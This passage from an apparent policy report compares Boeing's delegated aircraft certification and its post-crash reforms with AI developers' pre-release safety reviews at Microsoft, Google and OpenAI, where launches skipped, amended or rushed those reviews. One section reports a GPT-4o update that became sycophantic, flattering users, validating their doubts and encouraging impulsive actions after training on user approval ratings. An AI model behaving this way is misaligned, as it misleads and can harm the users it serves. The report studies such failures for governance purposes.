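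The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would have made a difference. It argued that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document that sets out a certification question and how to resolve it. Preparing it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots control with the column. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, and none dealt specifically with MCAS. The panel wrote after two crashes had drawn attention to MCAS, so it may have overestimated what a busy engineer would have noticed in 2016.

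Delegation also does not explain why FAA offices failed to share information with each other. The test pilots who knew about the redesign and the official who let Boeing delete MCAS from the manual all worked for the FAA. Reviewing more documents itself, rather than delegating them, would have helped the FAA only if it had also put together what its staff already knew.

FAA managers might have overruled even a well-informed FAA engineer. In a separate dispute over whether debris from a failed MAX engine could damage the rudder cable, they sided with Boeing against the recommendations of 18 agency officials, 13 of them technical experts. In February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the company's removal of some lightning protection from the wings of the 787. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision a week later. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he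 had not known about the 787 dispute until the committee raised it.

### A hazard that nobody had to decide on

The unit members stayed silent mostly because of what they assumed about pilots, and the FAA mostly because MCAS was described as a minor change. Pressure probably made doubts easier to drop, and heavy delegation removed the outsiders most likely to question the unit's answers. All four factors had their effect because the procedure never required anyone to answer yes or no to whether one sensor could safely trigger, again and again, such a powerful system that the pilots didn't know about.

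Unit members could refuse to sign a finding, but this power could not stop a hazard that was never put to them for a decision. The sensor question came up in an email, and a colleague's reply settled it. The simulator result stayed in an internal requirements document that Boeing did not have to submit. The redesign went to programme leaders for approval, and Boeing did not update the certification plans, although an update would have alerted the FAA. The safety analyses that eventually reached the unit for signature were incomplete.

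The lesson doesn't excuse two members of the unit, who each faced a decision and sided with the company. In 2013, one agreed to a description of MCAS knowing that colleagues wanted it to limit scrutiny. In 2017, the other accepted a three-year delay in repairing an alert that the approved design required.

The rules made it easy to do so. According to the House committee, not all of these episodes broke FAA regulations or guidance, and no specific rule required unit members to report their concerns. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but no "noncompliances". The inspector general's auditors also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

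The House committee concluded that the certification process was defective because an aircraft that met the rules had crashed twice. The FAA responded that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs" but said it welcomed the scrutiny (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). It later agreed to carry out all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations (Shepardson, 2021, *U.S. audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*).

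An AI developer's reviewers could face the same gap. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend a launch without considering the most important risk if a worrying test result stays in an engineer's notes, or if the company retrains the model after the group's review.

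## Boeing after the crashes: attempts to protect company approvers, 2019–2026

In December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Parts of the Act were meant to make it safer for unit members to refuse approval. They could address the fear of retaliation that some unit members had reported in 2016, which an employed safety officer in any industry might share. But they could fix only some of what had gone wrong on the MAX, because nobody had asked the approvers to decide on the worst hazard.

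### What the 2020 Act changed

The Act requires the FAA to approve new unit members, but Boeing still sets members' pay, decides on their promotion and ranks them for layoffs.

The Act also prohibits a company's employees from interfering with a unit member's work, including through threats or conflicting duties. The FAA can fine the individual as well as the company, so a manager who would be unaffected by a fine on Boeing could, in principle, be fined personally for pressuring a unit member to sign.

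The FAA took until September 2022 to turn these provisions into instructions. It told ODA holders to rewrite their manuals so that the companies would report allegations of interference to the FAA and resolve them promptly, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The company investigates first, and the FAA then accepts or rejects its conclusion. Boeing published its revised manual in June 2023, two and a half years after Congress passed the Act.

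The Act also gave unit members direct contact with the FAA by requiring the agency to assign them expert advisers, though only at companies that make large airliners or their engines. Those companies are Boeing, GE Aviation and Pratt & Whitney, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022). Tom Galantowicz, who ran Boeing's ODA, said each of its unit members now had a named contact at the FAA.

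Finally, Congress ordered an expert panel to review companies that design and build airliners under an ODA. The panel began work in March 2023 and reviewed only Boeing. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (FAA, 2024), gives the fullest account of what Boeing changed.

The Act told the FAA to require a code of ethics that makes safety a manufacturer's highest priority. The panel noticed that Boeing had made a small change in the opposite direction. In August 2023, seven months after the FAA proposed the rule, Boeing replaced "we make safety our top priority", from its April 2022 safety policy, with "safety is our foundation".

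### New reporting lines at Boeing

Boeing began to reorganise before Congress acted. In 2019 its board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and the company announced that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer under the chief engineer. It also separated the administration of the ODA from the design engineers and the business units. The ODA unit is now part of the safety officer's organisation.

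Boeing also grouped the unit members who did the most certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience. These members therefore report to a manager whose own job is certification, not to the manager of a design team that a refusal might delay. In 2022 Boeing added an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser to whom unit members can take concerns about their work.

On paper, this is a much better reporting line for reviewers. An objection can reach the top of the company without passing through the people who have to deliver the aircraft. The objection still goes to a chief executive who wants the aircraft delivered, although the board now has a committee to oversee safety.

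Executive pay changed less. Boeing's board can now reclaim bonuses from executives who break safety rules or negligently supervise someone who does. But the panel calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022.

### Fines, interviews and surveys

In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million over events at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. Most of this, $1,066,655, was for a case about reporting lines. The agency alleged that Boeing had placed members of two ODA units under managers without approved ODA positions, an arrangement that lasted from November 2017 to July 2019. It also alleged that managers outside the ODA put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them from September 2018 to May 2019, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The remaining $184,522 concerned the inspection of a single 787-9 on 26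 February 2020.

The FAA found that the unit members had nevertheless made sure that the aircraft conformed and were safe before certifying them. This is some of the best evidence that company approvers can withstand pressure. But they were comparing finished aircraft with an approved design, which is easier to defend against an impatient manager than a judgement about how pilots will react to new software. Boeing resolved the allegations for $1.2 million in February 2021.

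That summer the FAA interviewed 32 Boeing employees about the unit. Stars and Stripes reported that Ian Won, the acting head of the FAA's Boeing oversight office, then wrote to the company that the way it appointed and managed unit members gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". One employee described a view in the company that unit members were "supposed to be a rubber stamp". The unit had about 1,400 members, so the interviews could show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

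Two surveys give a better idea of that. Boeing ran the first itself in 2019, and in May 2022 it commissioned the second from Integrity Lab, a corporate culture firm that worked with the FAA on the questions.

| | 2019 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the survey | Boeing | Integrity Lab, for Boeing |
| Unit members invited | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Response rate | 60% | 71% |
| Had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference | 37.1% | 24.1% |
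| Had encountered or perceived interference | 40.1% | 13.9% |

The response rates were high for this kind of survey, but nonrespondents could still change the results. About 290 members did not reply in 2022. The share of all members who feared retaliation that year was 17% if none of the nonrespondents did and 46% if all of them did. The same calculation for 2019 gives a range of 22% to 62%. Because the ranges overlap, the survey data does not prove that fear declined. It probably did, since nonrespondents would have had to differ a lot between the two years to cancel out the 13-point drop among respondents. Aviation Week also warned that the change of surveyor makes the results harder to compare.

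The improvement looks smaller when measured from Boeing's 2016 survey, in which the figure was 29%, only about five points higher than in 2022.

Reported interference fell by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2022, while concern about retaliation fell by only a third. Interference may have fallen partly because the unit no longer issued the final certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787, which the FAA had taken over by May 2022. FAA managers told the inspector general's auditors that unit members are most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can deliver an aircraft.

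The FAA was not fully satisfied either. In June 2022 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five, and in the accompanying letter Won asked for better protection of unit members whose concerns threatened schedules or budgets.

### What the expert panel found

The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations, many of them about safety culture in general. It concluded that the ODA reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them.

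Boeing could still punish unit members through their salaries and furlough rankings. Some members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Colleagues would easily notice such treatment, even if they would find it hard to prove that it was retaliation.

Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. An engineer's company supervisor, who influences pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of how well the engineer had done the FAA's work. Assigning an engineer to a new supervisor therefore did not necessarily end the engineer's dependence on the old one.

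Many employees did not trust Boeing's channels for complaints. Interviewees doubted that Speak Up, the company's confidential reporting portal, was anonymous, and most preferred to tell their manager. Managers could also end up investigating reports from their own chain of command. When the panel asked for data on whether the new protections for the unit worked, Boeing provided none.

FAA staff also described cases in which the agency's managers had reached an agreement with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. Managers could do this without putting any pressure on the unit member. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed question.

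The panel did not count how often any of this happened. Its evidence came largely from interviews, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Even so, their accounts match the surveys, in which fear of retaliation persisted after much of the interference had ended.

### Complaints that stayed open for a year

The Act's ban on interference depends on someone investigating complaints quickly, but the inspector general's October 2024 audit shows that this was not happening. Of 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average, and two cases had been open for over two years.

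Both Boeing and the FAA caused delays. Before Boeing revised its manual in June 2023, it took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. Afterwards it did so within seven days. But it kept leaving out details the FAA needed to judge its investigation, so FAA staff had to ask for them and wait. In September 2023 the FAA added a central review team to make its decisions more consistent, which lengthened its own time limit from 30 days to 75.

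A refusal to sign might delay an aircraft delivery by days or weeks. A unit member who reported being pressed to sign would typically have waited about a year for a ruling, while working for the same company and perhaps the same manager. A fast notification system doesn't do much to help someone during that wait.

The number of allegations also looks low, given that about 99 respondents to the 2022 survey had encountered or perceived interference. The survey and the case files cover different periods and may define interference differently, but the gap suggests that many members never complained formally.

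### A refusal on the 737 MAX

On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced a case close to the situation this report considers for AI developers. A Boeing ODA unit member had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards. A Boeing employee outside the ODA pressed the member to sign off on it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

This happened between September 2023 and February 2024, after Boeing had reorganised the unit, appointed an ombudsperson and rewritten its manual. At the time, only FAA staff could issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so the disputed signature was presumably for an earlier approval. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether the member eventually signed.

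The FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319, the most the law allowed. The fines covered far more than the pressure on one approver. The FAA had found hundreds of quality-system violations at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems in Kansas. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification. Some of the violations related to the accident of 5 January 2024, in which a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight.

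Before the crashes, Boeing's list price for a 737 MAX 8 was about $122 million, although airlines usually negotiate large discounts. If an airline pays $50 million for one, the entire penalty equals about 6% of that price. Only part of the penalty relates to the unit member, and the FAA did not say how much.

However, Boeing stood to gain less from the signature than the price of the aircraft, because a refusal usually only delays payment and doesn't cancel the sale. At an interest rate of 8% a year, receiving $50 million a week late costs about $77,000. If the whole fine were for this one incident, the expected fine would exceed that cost if the chance of exposure was above about 2.5%. If only a tenth of the fine were for this incident, the chance would have to be above about 25%. Boeing would gain more from the signature if the delay made it miss a delivery target or compensate the airline,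 or if the dispute held up many aircraft at once.

A fine large enough to deter Boeing from pressing for a single signature may thus still fail to deter the employee who does the pressing, because that person has a schedule to meet and does not pay the fine. The FAA announced penalties only against Boeing, although the 2020 Act allows it to fine individuals.

Boeing paid the fine in full in January 2026. The payment became public only in September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of Boeing, had earlier called the fine inadequate and said the company could treat it as "the cost of doing business".

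### Taking back the certificates

The FAA had a stronger sanction than fines. On 26 November 2019 it took over issuing airworthiness certificates for every new 737 MAX, and on 15 February 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. Boeing kept the rest of its ODA and could continue building aircraft, but it could not deliver a 737 MAX or 787 until an FAA employee had signed its certificate.

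Taking the unit members out of the final inspection also protected them. When Boeing's own unit did these inspections, the company could present an aircraft at any time and expect a quick answer. When the FAA did them, it made Boeing schedule them in advance, so delivery managers could no longer do this.

The FAA was less careful about how Boeing would get the power back. In August 2023, officials in its oversight office asked to return it to Boeing. The official who drafted the request cited a steady improvement in quality. But when the inspector general's auditors analysed that official's data on the 737, they found that the average number of problems per inspection had been rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. On the 787, the FAA had done only three such inspections before making the request.

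The managers who made the request did not know that a different FAA group had open investigations into undue pressure. They argued that they could not tell whether Boeing's new protections worked until its employees were inspecting aircraft again. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out.

FAA officials told the auditors that the agency had criteria for returning the power, but the officials could not produce them. The inspector general's office recommended that the FAA set specific and measurable ones, with input from the team that oversees Boeing's ODA. The FAA agreed.

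### What the alternating weeks could show

On 26 September 2025, two weeks after proposing the $3.1 million in fines, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's ODA for another three years.

Alternating dealt with the problem the managers raised in 2023, because it let the FAA watch Boeing's approvers at work without relying on them for every aircraft. It was also a fairly good experiment, because aircraft certified in neighbouring weeks are built on the same lines by the same workers, with parts from the same suppliers, so gradual changes in production quality affect both groups about equally. If Boeing's approvers were letting defects through to meet the schedule, they should have recorded fewer problems than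 the FAA's inspectors did.

In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" over the previous eight months between the weeks when Boeing issued airworthiness certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. The agency allowed Boeing to issue the certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July, ending more than six years of restrictions on the MAX and more than four on the 787.

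The FAA gave no figures with its announcement and did not say what result would have led it to keep the power. The figures would have been worth publishing, because in the 2023 request an official had read a worsening trend as an improvement.

Even with good numbers, the comparison has limits. Everyone knew whether Boeing or the FAA was issuing certificates in a given week, and Boeing's approvers knew that the FAA would compare their findings with its own. They were probably under less pressure than in an ordinary year, because a scandal could have kept Boeing from regaining full authority to issue certificates.

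Eight months is also too short to reveal rare failures. According to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026), Boeing was building 42 MAX aircraft a month by November 2026. At that rate, each side would certify about 168 in eight months. If one aircraft in 200 had a serious defect, even perfect inspectors would have about a 43% chance of finding none in their share. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence of whether Boeing's approvers would catch such a defect.

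The comparison also covered only the approvers' findings, not the pressure they faced in making them. In the South Carolina cases, unit members kept to the standard despite pressure from managers, so their findings might have matched the FAA's perfectly while the pressure continued.

### Design approvals are a different test

Alternating weeks could not show whether Boeing's unit members would refuse to approve a bad design. If a design is dangerous, as it was when MCAS relied on one sensor, every correctly built aircraft has the same fault and passes its airworthiness inspection in either week. The FAA cannot easily run the same experiment on designs, because a manufacturer certifies each new model only once. An AI developer's reviewers are in a similar position, since they make one decision per model and there is no matching set of launches judged by outsiders.

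The FAA itself did much of the critical work on the MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft. When it approved the design on 3 August 2026, it said it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" in areas including flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). It required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system, and a new engine anti-ice system to keep the engine inlet from overheating and weakening the structure around it.

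On the original MAX, by contrast, the FAA had left the final safety analyses for MCAS to Boeing's unit. The agency did not say what share of the MAX 7's certification plans it had delegated, so that share cannot be compared with the 87% on the original aircraft. The review took almost a decade, though not all of that time was due to closer FAA involvement. It also does not show how the reformed unit would behave if the FAA again delegated the hardest questions to it.

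The inspector general is examining the FAA's oversight again. An audit announced on 20 November 2026 covers how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, including its recently revised method of assessing risk, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026), an article on the German aviation site airliners.de. The FAA said it would cooperate fully. The audit is mainly about production, so it may reveal little about whether unit members feel free to refuse approval.

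Boeing's approvers may come under more pressure before the auditors finish. Focal News reports that the company wants to raise MAX production to 47 aircraft a month and is preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs from its commercial aircraft business, some through layoffs.

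## Early AI launches that bypassed or overrode internal reviewers, 2022–2025

Even if a Boeing manager pressures a unit member, the aircraft still needs an approval that the FAA will accept. When AI developers began reviewing their models before release, no outside body required such an approval, so each company could decide how much its own review counted. Between 2022 and 2025, these reviews failed in four ways. Microsoft skipped one, a manager at Google amended and overruled another, and OpenAI compressed a third into one week to meet a launch date. A year later, OpenAI launched an update despite its testers' warning, which had no formal weight.

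OpenAI published its own account of the last case. The evidence for the others comes mostly from unnamed employees, former directors and testimony in a lawsuit, and the companies dispute parts of it.

### A review skipped: the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built them into products such as its Bing search engine. In 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft described the process in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. A model that reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including the results of simulated attacks and, in some cases,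 outside evaluations. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

A board like this could have had a release veto. OpenAI had indicated that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", according to Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But approval amounts to a veto only if nobody can launch without it. Three years after the board's creation, Warren and Trahan still had to ask what the threshold was, how the board made decisions, who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule them.

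In November 2022 Microsoft began testing a new Bing chatbot on the public in India, using an early version of GPT-4, without waiting for the board to decide whether to approve it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the chatbot already had problems similar to those that led Microsoft to limit conversations to five turns after the wider launch in February 2023. Microsoft ran the Indian test even though OpenAI had reportedly advised against it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker.

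OpenAI's directors, who sat above the safety board, learned of the test by chance. The New Yorker, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, reported that an employee took director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

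Helen Toner, another director at the time, said on a TED podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch, also in November 2022, from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). The directors therefore had no chance to block the launch beforehand, whatever their formal powers. A third director, Shivon Zilis, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

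Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4 in the Indian tests. It changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions. Madhyamam reports that the admission came after the New Yorker article of April 2026, but Warren and Trahan had already described it in August 2024. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft said that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4. That may be true of the version that OpenAI eventually released, but Microsoft did not mention the earlier test when it described the board.

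A joint board can bind two companies only if each can penalize the other for ignoring it. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, so it was poorly placed to penalize Microsoft. OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

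### The dispute over a later model

The second dispute about the Deployment Safety Board arose inside OpenAI and became part of the evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Murati checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found his account differed from Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had told the truth, she answered "no".

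Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the more serious allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom. Murati's testimony does not support this if she was describing the same model, because she said she sent it through the board anyway, according to AI Directory. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume the allegation was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable view of a director's duty, but it is not evidence that the release happened as Molo described.

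Murati's own account deserves more weight because she gave it under oath and took part in the conversation it describes. She now runs a competing company, but she testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, so she does not seem to have been looking for reasons to remove him. Under cross-examination, Altman said he believed he was "completely trustworthy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

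If Murati is right, the review took place only because she questioned what the chief executive had told her. Someone who can declare a model exempt from review does not have to overrule the reviewers, who may never learn about the model. At OpenAI, the company's own lawyers and executives decided whether the board would review the model, whereas in aviation the FAA decides which findings to reserve for itself.

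Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the same jury that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products during her years there. Her testimony helps explain why people would look for exemptions, but it does not establish what happened to any particular model.

Both companies have since changed their procedures. OpenAI now has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that can halt a release. Microsoft publishes annual reports on its AI safety work, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* includes a chapter on how it decides whether to release models and systems. Published procedures make a skipped step easier to recognise afterwards, but they do less to prevent a product team from starting a test in one country before the reviewers have finished.

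### A review rewritten: Google's Bard

Google had a responsible innovation group to uphold its AI principles, but most products could launch without an ethics review. Two employees told Bloomberg that reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions included Google Cloud products and customer deals, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Bloomberg's report, which appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

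Google scored products on their readiness for release, and after ChatGPT's success it became willing to accept lower scores. In December 2022 its leaders declared a "code red". They also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the assessment of possible harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the responsible innovation group that some compromises might be necessary. Engineers would still have to reach 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

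Employees objected to Google's chatbot, Bard, in the weeks before its launch. One tester called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its scuba-diving advice could lead to serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee asked colleagues in an internal message not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Managers could ignore the opinions of individual staff, but in March members of Gennai's own team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

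People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled the evaluation. She gave a different account, saying she "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders then approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

Both accounts could be true. Even on Gennai's version, the leaders received an analysis that the reviewers' superior had changed. She says she made the list of risks longer, which is unlikely to have hidden them. But she did not say whether the leaders also saw the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready, which mattered more than the length of the list. Leaders who see only a list of risks can decide that disclaimers will deal with them, but if they are also told that the product is not ready, they have to knowingly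 reject that judgement to launch it, and there is a record that they did.

Bard's limited first release doesn't clearly show that the review worked. According to the employees who spoke to Bloomberg, Google's leaders had decided months earlier to call new products "experiments", because they thought the public might then forgive the flaws. The reviewers may still have won some additional guardrails.

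Google opened Bard to the public in March. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile and that the company had instructed them not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees thought Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than rival chatbots. They may have been right, and that would be a respectable reason to launch, but it would not explain why the reviewers' superior had to amend their work before the leaders saw it.

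In May 2026, Google joined Microsoft and Musk's company xAI in backing government-led testing of their models, according to UC Today's *The New Standard*. Government testers could confirm an internal reviewer's concerns, and a Google manager could not edit their findings. But government testing does not determine who at Google may overrule a reviewer who concludes that a product is not ready.

### A review squeezed by a date: GPT-4o

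OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its new preparedness rules. A preparedness team tested the model for catastrophic risks and gave the results to the recently created Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Under the rules set out in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

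OpenAI's leaders set the launch date before they had the test results. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from staff. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper.

A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed in the weeks before and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the SAG that there would be little time to study the results.

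In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because a reviewer who found a problem would not have had to ask OpenAI to cancel a public event and delay its new product. The company would have lost only the improvements made since the earlier version.

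But the fallback could help only if the testers found the problem in time. Uncertainty delays a launch that waits for the review, but when the date is fixed, a reviewer has to ask for a postponement, and an unfinished investigation is a weak basis for asking. The SAG had an especially difficult task because it had to judge results that arrived late in a process it had never used on a major model.

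A week could be enough to test a final model if staff had already tested a similar version and found it well below the danger thresholds. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI said that it did not score above medium in any category. There is no evidence that more time would have changed the result. The objection is to the procedure, because OpenAI could not know in advance that the first model to go through it would be an easy case.

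OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May but did not publish the system card, its detailed account of the safety tests, until 8 August, 87 days later. Outsiders therefore could not examine the evidence before the launch. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work, which was a partial stop, and would allow more time in future. The preparedness team's representative said he and his colleagues had told themselves not to do it that way again.

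### A warning with no formal weight: the April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI ran automated tests of each update's skills, such as mathematics and coding. Experts also talked to the model and judged whether its behaviour seemed right, which staff called a "vibe check". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

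The automated tests and the A/B test gave good results, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related questions, but its release process did not test for sycophancy.

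The company then had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update and cited users' positive reaction as the reason. It did not name the person who made the decision.

OpenAI should have been more sceptical of that reaction. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also included such ratings among its measures, so OpenAI had, in effect, trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then treated that approval as evidence of its quality. The expert testers were one of the few checks that did not depend on how much users liked the answers.

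The testers' warning was vague, though, and a company that cancelled every update that made a tester uneasy would release very few. But OpenAI could have waited while someone found out what was bothering them. The delay would probably have done the business little harm, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so few customers can have been waiting for it. Unlike the rush to release Bard, this launch can be explained without much commercial pressure. The testers' opinion conflicted with the numbers from the other checks, and no rule required anyone to resolve the conflict before launch. At Boeing, a unit member's emailed question about MCAS's single sensor had been just as easy to set aside.

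OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

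The company also changed its launch rules, saying it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on testers' impressions of these problems even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, let some users volunteer for earlier trials, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

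These are improvements, and the commitment on testers' impressions addresses the specific conflict that OpenAI had mishandled. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether an impression was serious enough to block a launch. If that person also wants the launch, the testers are still only advisers, though their advice is now harder to dismiss.

### How outsiders found out

The chance of exposure (q in the first section's formula) depends on someone telling the public that a review failed. The four cases differ greatly in how long that took.

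| Launch | What outsiders did not know | Time until it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India | The safety board had not approved the test | About 19 months | A former OpenAI employee and The New York Times |
| Bard | Reviewers had judged it not ready | About a month | Employees who spoke to Bloomberg |
| GPT-4o | Testers had one week | Two months | Employees who spoke to The Washington Post |
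| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers had felt uneasy | One week | OpenAI |

In the first three cases, the public learned what had happened because current or former employees talked. An executive considering an override therefore has to worry mainly about colleagues disclosing it, and q falls if they are afraid to speak. The table cannot show how high q usually is, because it omits overrides that nobody disclosed. It may also omit successful stops, since a company has little reason to announce that it nearly released something dangerous.

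Exposure also came too late to affect any of the four launches. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations within two days, and it disclosed the testers' unease only afterward. The preparedness tests check for different dangers, such as help with a biological weapon. A user who got that help would have no reason to complain, so a company that released such a model by mistake could not count on user feedback to reveal the danger.

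## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its two formal delays

In 2022 OpenAI's directors learned by chance about the Indian test of GPT-4, too late to stop it. A committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can now halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. The employees who test and review OpenAI's models advise management but cannot halt a release themselves. Their objections can block a launch only if the directors hear of them and agree.

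### How the committee got its power

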